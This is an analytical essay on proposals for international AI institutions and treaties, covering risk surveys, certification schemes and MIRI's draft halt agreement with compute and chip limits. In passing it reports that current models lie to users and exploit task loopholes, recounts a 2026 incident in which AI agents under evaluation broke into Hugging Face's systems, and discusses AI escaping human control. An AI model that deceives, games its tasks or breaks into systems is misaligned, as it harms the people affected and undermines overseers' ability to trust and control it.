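# The case for global institutions and treaties on advanced AI

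## Deciding whether national rules are enough

Countries mostly regulate technology under their own national laws. They make exceptions for a few technologies whose failures can cross borders. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes, and another UN agency sets common safety standards for civil aviation. Since 2023 a loose group of researchers, campaigners and company leaders has argued that advanced AI needs similar treatment. They mean frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, which could pose serious risks to public safety. Many worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

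Their proposals are of two kinds. Academic governance researchers mostly favour international bodies that would regulate AI development while it continues, modelled on the IAEA, the civil aviation regime or CERN, the intergovernmental physics laboratory. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), for instance, proposes an organisation to certify that countries regulate AI adequately. Other proposals are for treaties that would impose a halt, an internationally agreed stop to the development of more capable general AI until set conditions are met. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long worked on the control of superhuman AI, has drafted such a treaty. PauseAI, a protest movement, and ControlAI, which lobbies legislators, also campaign for stopping, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, organised the 2023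 open letter that asked for a six-month pause. Supporters of both kinds of proposal reject national pluralism, the view that each country should govern AI by its own values and institutions, without common binding rules.

In May 2023, OpenAI published an early and influential proposal, *Governance of superintelligence*, in which Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence projects. For any project above a certain level of capability or computing resources, an international authority could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Later writers turned the computing test into a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), above which a licence, monitoring or a ban applies. Altman, Brockman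 and Sutskever also suggested a joint project under major governments, or an agreed yearly limit on how fast frontier capability may grow. They expected companies to adopt parts of the proposal voluntarily, and individual countries to follow, before any agency existed.

OpenAI's 2023 post "Governance of superintelligence" argued against a halt, on the grounds that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and that even this might fail. Much of the later research on verifying a treaty is an attempt to answer this objection.

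### The premises

The argument against national pluralism has four premises, and they differ a good deal in how much they prove.

AI can clearly cause harm across borders. Trager and colleagues point out that people anywhere can reach a model over the internet, that a phishing campaign can target any country, and that someone could release a pathogen far from where an AI designed it. But ordinary cybercrime also crosses borders, and countries handle it mostly with national law and some cooperation.

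A trained model is a digital file that a thief can copy exactly and carry on a consumer-grade drive. Running the model takes far less computing power than the enormous amount needed to train it. Barring a dangerous model from a country's market therefore doesn't keep it away from people there. Trager and colleagues conclude that rules have to apply before and during training, which may be happening in another jurisdiction.

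Governments that want their AI firms to win are tempted to undercut each other with lax rules, and firms under market pressure will cut corners on safety wherever the law lets them. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives who want governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on the whole field. These accounts are good evidence that the pressure exists, but weaker evidence that governments will give in to it. Trager and colleagues themselves note an opposing pressure, since firms under strict rules lobby to have their foreign competitors bound as well, as American industry is believed to have done over the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects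 the ozone layer.

Finally, if an AI system anywhere escaped human correction and could do damage on a global scale, everyone would be affected, and it would matter very little which country had licensed it.

MIRI's case rests almost entirely on this last premise. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) distinguish dangers that humanity could probably survive, such as war, misuse and mass unemployment, from AI that could permanently disempower people. An AI's goals come from automated training rather than being written by developers. Training sets billions or trillions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from them what the system will pursue in circumstances unlike its training. Current models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite their developers' best efforts. Scher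 and colleagues say they do not fully defend the claim that alignment is this hard, and argue only that success is far from guaranteed.

The argument for a global rule is that if nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, regulators don't know either, and a cautious country that stops alone merely gives the lead to the next one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcement elsewhere, developers in other countries might catch up in a couple of years. These are rough figures, based on how far model developers trailed one another in 2025, and how far the frontier is from superintelligence is a separate unknown. But the followers can catch up just by continuing their work, even if no firm relocates and no government loosens its rules.

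### What the surveys asked

How much this should worry a government depends on how likely the catastrophe is. For evidence of that, MIRI cites a survey of experts in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey, which 2,778 researchers with recent papers at six leading venues answered in the autumn of 2023. Respondents were told to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

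The median answer for that outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. The share of respondents who answered 10% or more had been higher a year earlier, at 48%. Grace and colleagues also asked more directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment, in three questions put to different subsets of the sample. The medians for those questions were 5% or 10%, and the means were between 14% and 19%. So MIRI reports the survey correctly, but the typical respondent gave half the 10% on which MIRI bases its argument.

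Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part, so critics suspect that worried people answered more often. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the method that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median. Her reply is fairly convincing, but the wording of the questions is a bigger problem. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The 38% figure shows that serious worry is common among AI researchers, but it is weak evidence of how large the risk is.

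Newer surveys have asked different questions. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the views of a standing panel of AI experts, collected in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe before 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, if AI progress to 2030 is slow. The median was 10% if progress over that period is rapid, meaning that AI matches or beats the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security experts with support from the Future of Life Institute, one of the advocates. The think tank's report, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, found that 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached the level at which they would question the push for continued American leadership in AI.

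AI researchers' opinions on the pace of development may have shifted more than their opinions on the risk. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 35% of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The questions differ, so the size of the shift is uncertain. Some individual warnings have also become blunter. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

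### Ten developers in ten countries

Even a reliable estimate of the total risk would not settle whether the rules need to be universal. A respondent's 10% estimate covers all developers everywhere, so it doesn't show how much of the danger a group of careful countries could remove without the rest. Suppose, hypothetically, that ten developers work in ten countries, and each has an independent 2% risk of causing a global catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. Suppose also that strict safety rules cut a developer's risk to 0.1%.

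| Invented case | Total risk |
|---|---|
| No country has strict rules | 18.3% |
| Nine countries adopt them, one does not | 2.9% |
| All ten adopt them | 1.0% |
| Nine adopt them, and three of the nine developers move to the lax country | 8.3% |
| Nine adopt them, and all nine developers move | 18.3% |

If developers stay where they are, nine of ten countries acting separately get about nine-tenths of the benefit of a universal rule, so the holdout does limited harm. But if the developers all move to the lax country and pose the same risk as before, the strict rules achieve nothing. The case for universal rules therefore depends heavily on displacement, the shift of AI development to countries with weaker rules. Investment, researchers and customers can move to the lax country even if the firms stay, with much the same result.

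The case for universal participation also holds if a single developer is very dangerous. If the lone holdout poses a 20% risk, the total risk is 20.7%, even if the other nine developers are careful. MIRI takes this view, though it would probably consider 20% too low. That is why its argument doesn't depend on displacement, while the argument from Trager and colleagues does.

The total risk also depends on whether the developers' failures are independent. If all ten use the same methods and would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the total is only 2%, but it stays at 2% until the last of them complies.

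The argument that strict national rules would push AI developers to countries with looser ones rests mostly on incentives, and how strong this effect would be in practice is an empirical question. Frontier developers depend on data centres and specialised chips from a small number of suppliers, so they are harder to move than a software start-up. Moving is also profitable only if the strict countries keep buying the product, and Trager and colleagues design their certification scheme around this dependence.

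### What would stay national

Few advocates want global rules for everything AI does. Trager and colleagues say that states need not agree on "one-size-fits-all" regulation, since societies hold different values and should express them in national policy. They cite privacy, where the EU, the United States and China already differ. They want a common minimum standard only for shared dangers, such as threats to public safety. Every participating state would have to meet that safety standard but could set its other AI rules itself. OpenAI likewise left it to individual countries to define what an AI may say, and wanted no licences or audits for systems below the threshold. Even the halt that Scher and colleagues propose would preserve access to current AI applications.

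The exemption for military AI fits poorly with the argument. Trager and colleagues confine their scheme to civilian AI because private firms do most frontier development and because military arms control will be slower and harder. It is sensible to start there. But a loss of control in a military project would affect everyone just as much, so the fourth premise also applies to military AI, which their institution would not cover.

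### Objections and replies

The most basic objection is that nobody has shown the catastrophe to be likely. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a transformative technology like electricity and the internet. They reject the view of it as a separate species or a potential autonomous superintelligence. If they are right, no single developer poses a very high risk, and MIRI's argument for universal rules fails.

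Advocates answer that policy should not require certainty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that there is no objective probability of doom and that people define "doom" differently, but argues that policy decisions should still consider how likely knowledgeable experts think catastrophe is. Grace adds, in AI Impacts' defence of the survey, that every policy relies on guesses about the future, including doing nothing. Scher and colleagues call even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and note that the nuclear industry takes stringent precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly.

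These replies answer the demand for proof, but they are less persuasive to someone who thinks the true risk is one in a hundred thousand. Surveys will not settle that disagreement, because the wording of a question can change people's estimates so much. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt has drawbacks: forgone benefits, some openings for authoritarian abuse, the loss of the American lead, leaks of sensitive information through verification, and losses to industry and markets. A minimum standard has much smaller drawbacks, so a much smaller risk would justify it.

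A second objection is that varied national rules let countries learn from one another. Nobody yet knows which AI rules work. If one country tries licensing, another liability and a third mandatory testing, all of them can watch the results. A bad common rule would affect every country at once, and undoing it would take a negotiation. Advocates of minimum standards can accept most of this, because countries could still experiment with stricter rules. For catastrophic risks, though, they would say that countries can learn from a failed experiment only if they survive it. Experts on the 2026 panel disagreed on this point. Some of them, according to Forecasting Research, expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before the largest ones occurred, which would give national learning a chance to work. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only at capability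 levels where humanity could not recover from a failure.

The third objection concerns priorities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take AI's transformative potential seriously and expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Because they also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they want a broad set of defences with resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, at its centre. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences today. They grant that slowing the pace of change can gain valuable time, but they fault some of the AI industry's strongest critics for relying on slower capability growth as the main protection.

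A country can build much of its resilience without anyone else's consent, and developers moving to laxer countries does not undo it. Advocates of treaties rarely discuss this advantage. In the invented example, if better defences halved the chance that any developer's accident grows into a catastrophe, the total risk would fall from 18.3% to 9.6%, even if all ten developers were in the same lax country. Whether defences could achieve anything like this depends on the threat. Secure software and disease surveillance plausibly help against criminals with AI tools. But Scher and colleagues fear a system that outthinks the people running the defences, and they would expect resilience to do very little against it.

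## Choosing the kind of institution

A government that accepts the need for some common rules still has to decide what an international body should do. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, lists eight possible functions and groups them into four model institutions. It compares the options without advocating one, and does not claim that its grouping is the most promising.

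| Function | What the body would do | Model institution |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Study how to make AI reliable and hard to misuse | AI Safety Project |
| Consensus | Establish what experts agree on about opportunities and risks | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Development | Build frontier AI | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Access | Distribute AI and help countries use it | Frontier AI Collaborative |
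| Standards | Set safety rules | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Implementation | Help countries apply the rules | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Monitoring | Audit, certify or license | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Control of inputs | Track or restrict chips, models and data | Advanced AI Governance Organization |

They judge that only monitoring and control of inputs clearly address rivalry between states, though joint development and shared access might too. A body that only studies risks or writes standards can help willing governments, but it leaves them just as tempted to undercut each other.

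### Four models

The Commission on Frontier AI would resemble the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Its experts would develop a shared account of what AI can do and how dangerous it is, which might make later rules easier to negotiate. For the IPCC assessment that Ho and colleagues cite, 234 scientists from 66 states used 14,000 papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI was thin by comparison, and governments might also pressure the experts. Ho and colleagues call the objective worthwhile in most circumstances, but they doubt that a commission with broad political representation could build consensus effectively. Less formal advisory panels might keep up better with the technology.

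The UN General Assembly later established a body of this kind, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It has 40 experts from all regions, and one of its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, co-wrote the paper with Ho. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By 21 September the panel had published a brief on the breach, announced in its *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The panel found that stopping this incident did not guarantee that humans could keep control of more capable agents, but it did not predict a severe loss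 of control.

So the panel can work quickly, which was in doubt in 2023, but the political doubt remains. Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he argues that such panels lose authority unless they balance scientific independence against political legitimacy.

The Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check that they do. Its precedents differ in how intrusive they are. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, countries report on themselves. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which works against money laundering, examine whether a country's laws and regulators are good enough. The IAEA goes further by inspecting sites, and an AI counterpart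 might inspect large data centres. Ho and colleagues expect agreement to get harder as the monitoring gets more intrusive. They think such an organisation may be valuable if the risks are global and no country can protect itself by technical defences alone. Someone who expects countries to be able to protect themselves through resilience will reject the second condition.

The Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire or develop advanced AI and share it. One precedent is Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for low-income countries. Another is the IAEA's fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel meant to keep countries from needing to enrich their own uranium. The Collaborative could support development or reward countries that accept safety rules. But poor countries often lack the infrastructure and training to benefit from AI, and some recipients may use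 a general-purpose system to cause harm. Ho and colleagues think the Collaborative could spread benefits but question whether it would do so better than other development programmes. They also find it unclear whether it would be viable as a legitimate institution for holding powerful AI.

Governments have begun to discuss a modest version of the Collaborative. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Sharing a small amount of computing power is much safer than sharing a frontier model, but it would give countries much less than the Collaborative was meant to.

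The AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together and give them large computing resources to work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse. Ho and colleagues model it on CERN and on ITER, the international fusion project. The main difficulty is that researchers need access to the best models, and people with that access might copy the weights or learn how to reproduce the models. Some of the work is less sensitive, because researchers can develop tests of dangerous behaviour through an ordinary remote connection, and those who study a model's internal workings may not need the newest one. The project could also draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful. Ho and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether this is the most effective way to pursue safety research.

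### What "CERN for AI" can mean

A "CERN for AI" could be a laboratory for pooled safety research, like the AI Safety Project, or a body that shares access to powerful systems, like the Collaborative. It could also be a single project in which governments build frontier AI together. This last version would require much more of governments, because companies and countries would have to give up their own frontier projects.

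In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a joint project of this last sort, a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. It would start with a pilot, grow as the pilot succeeded and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Belfield argues that it could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than a project run by a single technology company or state. He also expects costs to favor a joint project, since a frontier training run in 2030 might require hundreds of billions of dollars in cumulative investment.

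A joint project reduces racing only if it replaces its competitors. In the invented example of ten developers, merging them all into one project would cut the total risk from 18.3% to 2%, provided the merged project was no more dangerous than one of the originals. If governments instead added the joint project as an eleventh developer, the total would rise to 19.9%. Belfield's plan leaves agreements with adversaries to its last phase, so until then the Chinese government would probably see the partnership as a rival.

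Europe has planned something smaller, a European Frontier AI Initiative. According to the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, France, Germany and the European Commission intended to launch it in early 2026. CFG calls it the world's best-funded non-profit AI initiative and wants it to develop more reliable models. That could be good for Europe and for safety research, but adding another frontier developer does not by itself restrain the others.

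### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues leave research and development to other bodies and design a regulator in detail, starting from civil aviation. ICAO audits how each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, but leaves punishment to governments. If the American aviation regulator finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits states in a similar way, and ports can detain or turn away ships from states that fail. FATF puts countries with weak controls on money laundering on a "black" or "grey" list.

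Worldwide civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when ICAO was founded, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Trager and colleagues also report that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. These figures show that governments will submit to audits of this kind, but not how much the audits achieved, because aircraft improved enormously over the same period, and Trager and colleagues concede that trends in money laundering are hard to assess.

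For AI, they propose an International AI Organization (IAIO). It would begin by agreeing minimum standards with national regulators. The standards they sketch require each country to run a licensing system of its own:

- A developer needs a licence for any model whose training takes more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ FLOP. Before training starts, it tells the regulator what data, methods and hardware it will use, and the firm or an outside evaluator assesses the risks. The regulator can check that the run really took place on the declared hardware. It also controls access to the finished model.
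- A firm that trains models on a large scale needs a licence of its own, which depends on its security and its record of compliance.
- A data centre with more than, say, 1,000 specialised chips also needs a licence. It must account for the chips it buys, refuse computing power to unlicensed firms and projects, and report customers who train frontier models.

The 10²⁴ figure is only an example, and it is now low. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Belfield's figures, and he describes 10²⁶ as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny in national rules. MIRI's draft treaty also uses 10²⁴, but to ban training runs above it. Trager and colleagues say the threshold would have to change as algorithms improve, though it isn't obvious in which direction. It might need to fall because better algorithms let developers reach a dangerous capability with less computation, or rise because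 cheaper computation brings more harmless projects above the threshold.

The IAIO would then judge countries, while national regulators would judge firms. To get a certificate, a country would have to write the standards into law and show that it could reliably enforce them. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its firms, but the country would still have to impose any penalties itself. Certified states would bar imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries chips.

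Suppose a country called Norland has no AI licensing. A Norland firm trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, builds medical software on it and offers the software to hospitals in Southmark, a certified country. Southmark's law requires the seller to show where the AI was trained. Because it was trained in Norland, the hospitals can't buy the software. A carmaker in another certified country used the same model to design its brakes, so it can't export its cars to Southmark either, and it drops the Norland firm as a supplier. When the firm tries to buy more chips, the certified countries that make them refuse to sell.

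The firm now has a strong reason to ask its own government for regulation. Norland passes a licensing law, hires the IAIO to do the technical monitoring, and applies for a certificate. Once Norland is certified and the firm has its licences, the exports can resume. This pressure depends on how much the firm needs certified customers and suppliers. If the firm sold mainly at home and already had enough chips, Norland could ignore the IAIO.

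Southmark also has to be willing to turn the software away. Normally this creates a free-rider problem. Southmark gives up a good product, while every country benefits from safer AI, so each would like the others to do the enforcing. Trager and colleagues' strongest version of the scheme makes the trade bans themselves a condition of certification. Suppose Southmark would gain $1 billion a year by buying from Norland, and earns $20 billion a year by selling AI-related goods to other certified states. If the ban is voluntary, Southmark can buy from Norland and keep its other trade. If the ban is a condition of its certificate, buying from Norland puts the $20 billion at risk. This reverses the usual collective-action problem, because states that wanted to avoid enforcement would have to organise to change the international rules.

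This is clever, but the IAIO still has to decide to withdraw the certificate. That is easy to imagine for Southmark but much harder for the United States or China, because every other member would then have to restrict trade with one of the largest AI markets.

### Home regulators or international inspectors

An IAEA-style body would send its own inspectors to the developers. Belfield's version, an International AI Agency, would grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes, monitor whether countries comply and later try out inspections of data centres. Belfield would also deny advanced chips to states without a certified regime. Trager and colleagues rely on much the same sanction, and the two proposals differ mainly over who inspects the companies.

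Trager and colleagues want domestic regulators to oversee AI firms, so that technical secrets stay within each country. They note that states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology, and think leaks would be likely if an international body scrutinised the most advanced AI firms. They also expect national regulators to respond faster. The IAEA, for example, refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the process is slow and highly political. The United States and China, the countries that matter most for frontier AI, both have a veto there, so the council could hardly act against either.

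The nuclear precedent is also weaker than it looks because, under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspections verify the declarations only of states without nuclear weapons. In AI, the developers who most need watching are in the leading states.

But other countries may not trust a developer's home regulator. Hans Blix, as head of the IAEA, compared its work to that of a company that inspects lifts, and said that a sign from the building's owner might not be as credible. Trager and colleagues quote him to support letting the IAIO monitor firms for countries that ask. Yet his comparison counts against the rest of their design, in which the US government would vouch for American developers and the Chinese government for Chinese ones. The IAIO would audit the regulators, but rival governments would have to believe that these audits were enough.

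Trager and colleagues use the term "IAEA for AI" to mean an institution that would also cover military systems. Their own proposal exempts AI built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could avoid the licence requirement by moving a frontier project into its defence ministry.

### Where certification could fail

Tracing is the hardest practical problem. An inspector can see which airline owns a plane, but it may be impossible to tell from a finished product which AI helped design it. Trager and colleagues point to sustainable wood, which can't be identified by sight, so auditors track it from one certified company to the next. Digital marks of origin could help trace AI in a similar way, but a dishonest supplier can copy a model or leave out the mark, and Trager and colleagues admit that controls would have to change to deal with software.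 Chips are much easier to control because only one owner can have a given chip at a time. Belfield adds that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive nuclear-related goods under export control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. The ban on chip exports therefore looks more workable than the ban on imports, although it does little about a country that already has enough chips.

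Weak tracing would also weaken the legal case. Trade law allows restrictions that protect life, health or essential security, and Trager and colleagues think the restrictions they propose would probably survive a challenge at the World Trade Organization. A panel would ask how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. It is easy to argue that preventing catastrophe is important, but it would be harder to defend an import ban that only honest firms obeyed.

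Speed is a concern in both papers. Ho and colleagues observe that standard-setting tends to be slow, while frontier models are outdated and widely available a year later. Trager and colleagues reply that governments can move fast when they want to, as in 1944, when 52 of them took about a month to negotiate the convention that created ICAO. But setting up an organisation is different from keeping its technical rules current. For that, Trager and colleagues suggest a private body or a public-private partnership, which could revise standards faster but would have to work harder to establish its legitimacy.

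Writing good standards may require knowing firms' secrets. An evaluator can test whether a model gives instructions for terrorism without knowing how it was built. Setting a compute threshold is harder, because a single unpublished advance might make training ten times more efficient, and if a firm told the IAIO about it, competitors could find out. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA's handling of national intelligence after the Gulf War, when it limited access to a few staff, had them sign nondisclosure agreements and punished breaches. They expect this to help but not fully solve the problem. They also note that regulators can estimate how efficient algorithms have become from a model's computing budget and test scores, without seeing the algorithms.

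The strong version of the scheme could also unravel. It depends on the size of the certified market, so each departure makes a certificate less valuable to the states that stay. If one of the largest markets left, other states would have more to gain from trading with it and less to lose by leaving too. Trager and colleagues accept that the exit of a few key markets might set off a cascade of departures, reducing the agreement to its voluntary version if it survived at all. They also expect the strong version to be harder to launch.

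The interests of the great powers are therefore decisive, and this is where the analogies with nuclear power and aviation are weakest. Even during the Cold War, the nuclear-armed states all wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, whereas the leading AI states want to overtake each other. Because some of them might use the IAIO's audits to spy, Trager and colleagues doubt that it should be a UN body. They see some common ground, since no great power wants a global catastrophe or wants small groups to be able to threaten it. They hope to keep the most advanced AI states in the organization by reserving board seats for them, as the IAEA does for states advanced in nuclear technology.

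Political support for a body with real powers has grown, though mostly outside the leading states. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). That month President Trump brought together technology executives to sign an agreement that *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation. Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy thinks an IAEA for AI is unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control (Lenta.ru, 2026, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*). In November UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent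 oversight. The UN already has its scientific panel, but the strongest control over inputs is still the export restrictions that the United States and a few allies place on chips and chipmaking equipment. Those governments decide who may buy without answering to any international body.

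## Writing and verifying a treaty to halt frontier development

The most detailed proposal for a halt, MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, is also based on controlling chips. It has fifteen articles and allows for a halt that lasts decades. Scher and colleagues wrote it as an example for governments to adapt. They call its numbers best guesses and expect governments to divide its contents among several agreements, as they did with nuclear weapons.

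### MIRI's draft agreement

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could later admit other powerful states. Below it, a Coalition Technical Body would track chips, monitor training and update the technical definitions. In an emergency, its director-general could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

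The rules for a training run depend on how much computation it uses:

| Computation used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | The developer needs no approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports its code, data and planned computation beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of post-training (further training of a finished model) | Banned |

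The post-training limit deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released the weights of many of them. Nobody can recall the released weights, but the limit would keep people from improving those models much. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the 10²⁴ FLOP training limit below the frontier because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with public weights, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The technical body could exempt safe projects, such as medical systems and self-driving cars, even above the limit.

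To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft covers any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. Countries would have 120 days to bring all such clusters into declared, monitored sites. A large data centre could stay where it is, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move the chips to a shared site and use them remotely. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

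The draft also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, let developers spread training over many small sites, or produce better AI chips. It does not restrict work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis.

A government that suspected cheating could ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Violators would face sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its chipmaking equipment. Other countries could still use force against it if it then pursued superintelligence.

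A serious weakness of the inspection clause is that either China or the United States could block a challenge inspection on its own territory, because each one needs the consensus of the Executive Council. To compensate, Scher and colleagues would have both governments use their own intelligence services to verify compliance and receive everything the technical body learns. That would help the United States find a hidden Chinese site, but if China then refused to open it, the United States could respond only with sanctions or force.

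Most of the clauses have arms-control precedents. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set limits so low that navies had to scrap existing ships. Under the START I treaty of 1991, Washington and Moscow shared data from missile tests and inspected each other's sites. Scher and colleagues say these precedents show that governments can adopt such rules, but not that the rules will work. Finke (2026) recounts in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that some parties violated the naval treaty before Japan gave notice to end it. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and Russia suspended its part in START I's successor, New START, before New START expired.

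MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt all of this at once. In the path it sketches, the United States and China first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips. Next they give each other confidential reports on their most consequential systems and advance notice of large training runs. They then negotiate limits and test the inspection methods on each other. Finally, they conclude the full agreement and bring in more countries.

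### The sixteen-chip limit

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a realistic rate for training, 16 of them deliver 16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At that speed, a run takes about 18 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and about five years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 50% utilisation and less precise arithmetic, which is twice as fast. On either set of assumptions, someone with an undeclared 16-chip cluster could pass the monitoring threshold within weeks but would need years to reach the ban.

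This protection weakens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the five-year job would need 1/27 of the computation after three years. If the requirement fell sixfold each year, the job would need 1/216.

| Time on 16 H100s to match a model that today takes: | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
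| Today | 18 days | 5 years |
| In three years, at threefold a year | 16 hours | 67 days |
| In three years, at sixfold a year | 2 hours | 8.4 days |

In the sixfold case, the developer would need about 4.6 × 10²¹ FLOP to match a model the treaty was meant to prevent. That is below the monitoring threshold, so the developer wouldn't have to report the training run. Progress can also come in jumps. The same researchers estimate that the transformer architecture behind today's language models cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

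Governments could keep lowering the thresholds, but eventually they would have to monitor ordinary consumer computers. Scher and colleagues consider that morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They also worry that an approach other than today's deep learning might need far less computation. They would rather not restrict research, but they think a halt would fail without such restrictions.

Recent evidence strengthens their argument but suggests that their compute thresholds would be less effective. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. A ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would probably still stop a typical frontier run today.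 But if progress comes mainly from better algorithms, a limit on computation doesn't restrict its main source, and the halt depends mostly on the research ban, which is the hardest part to verify.

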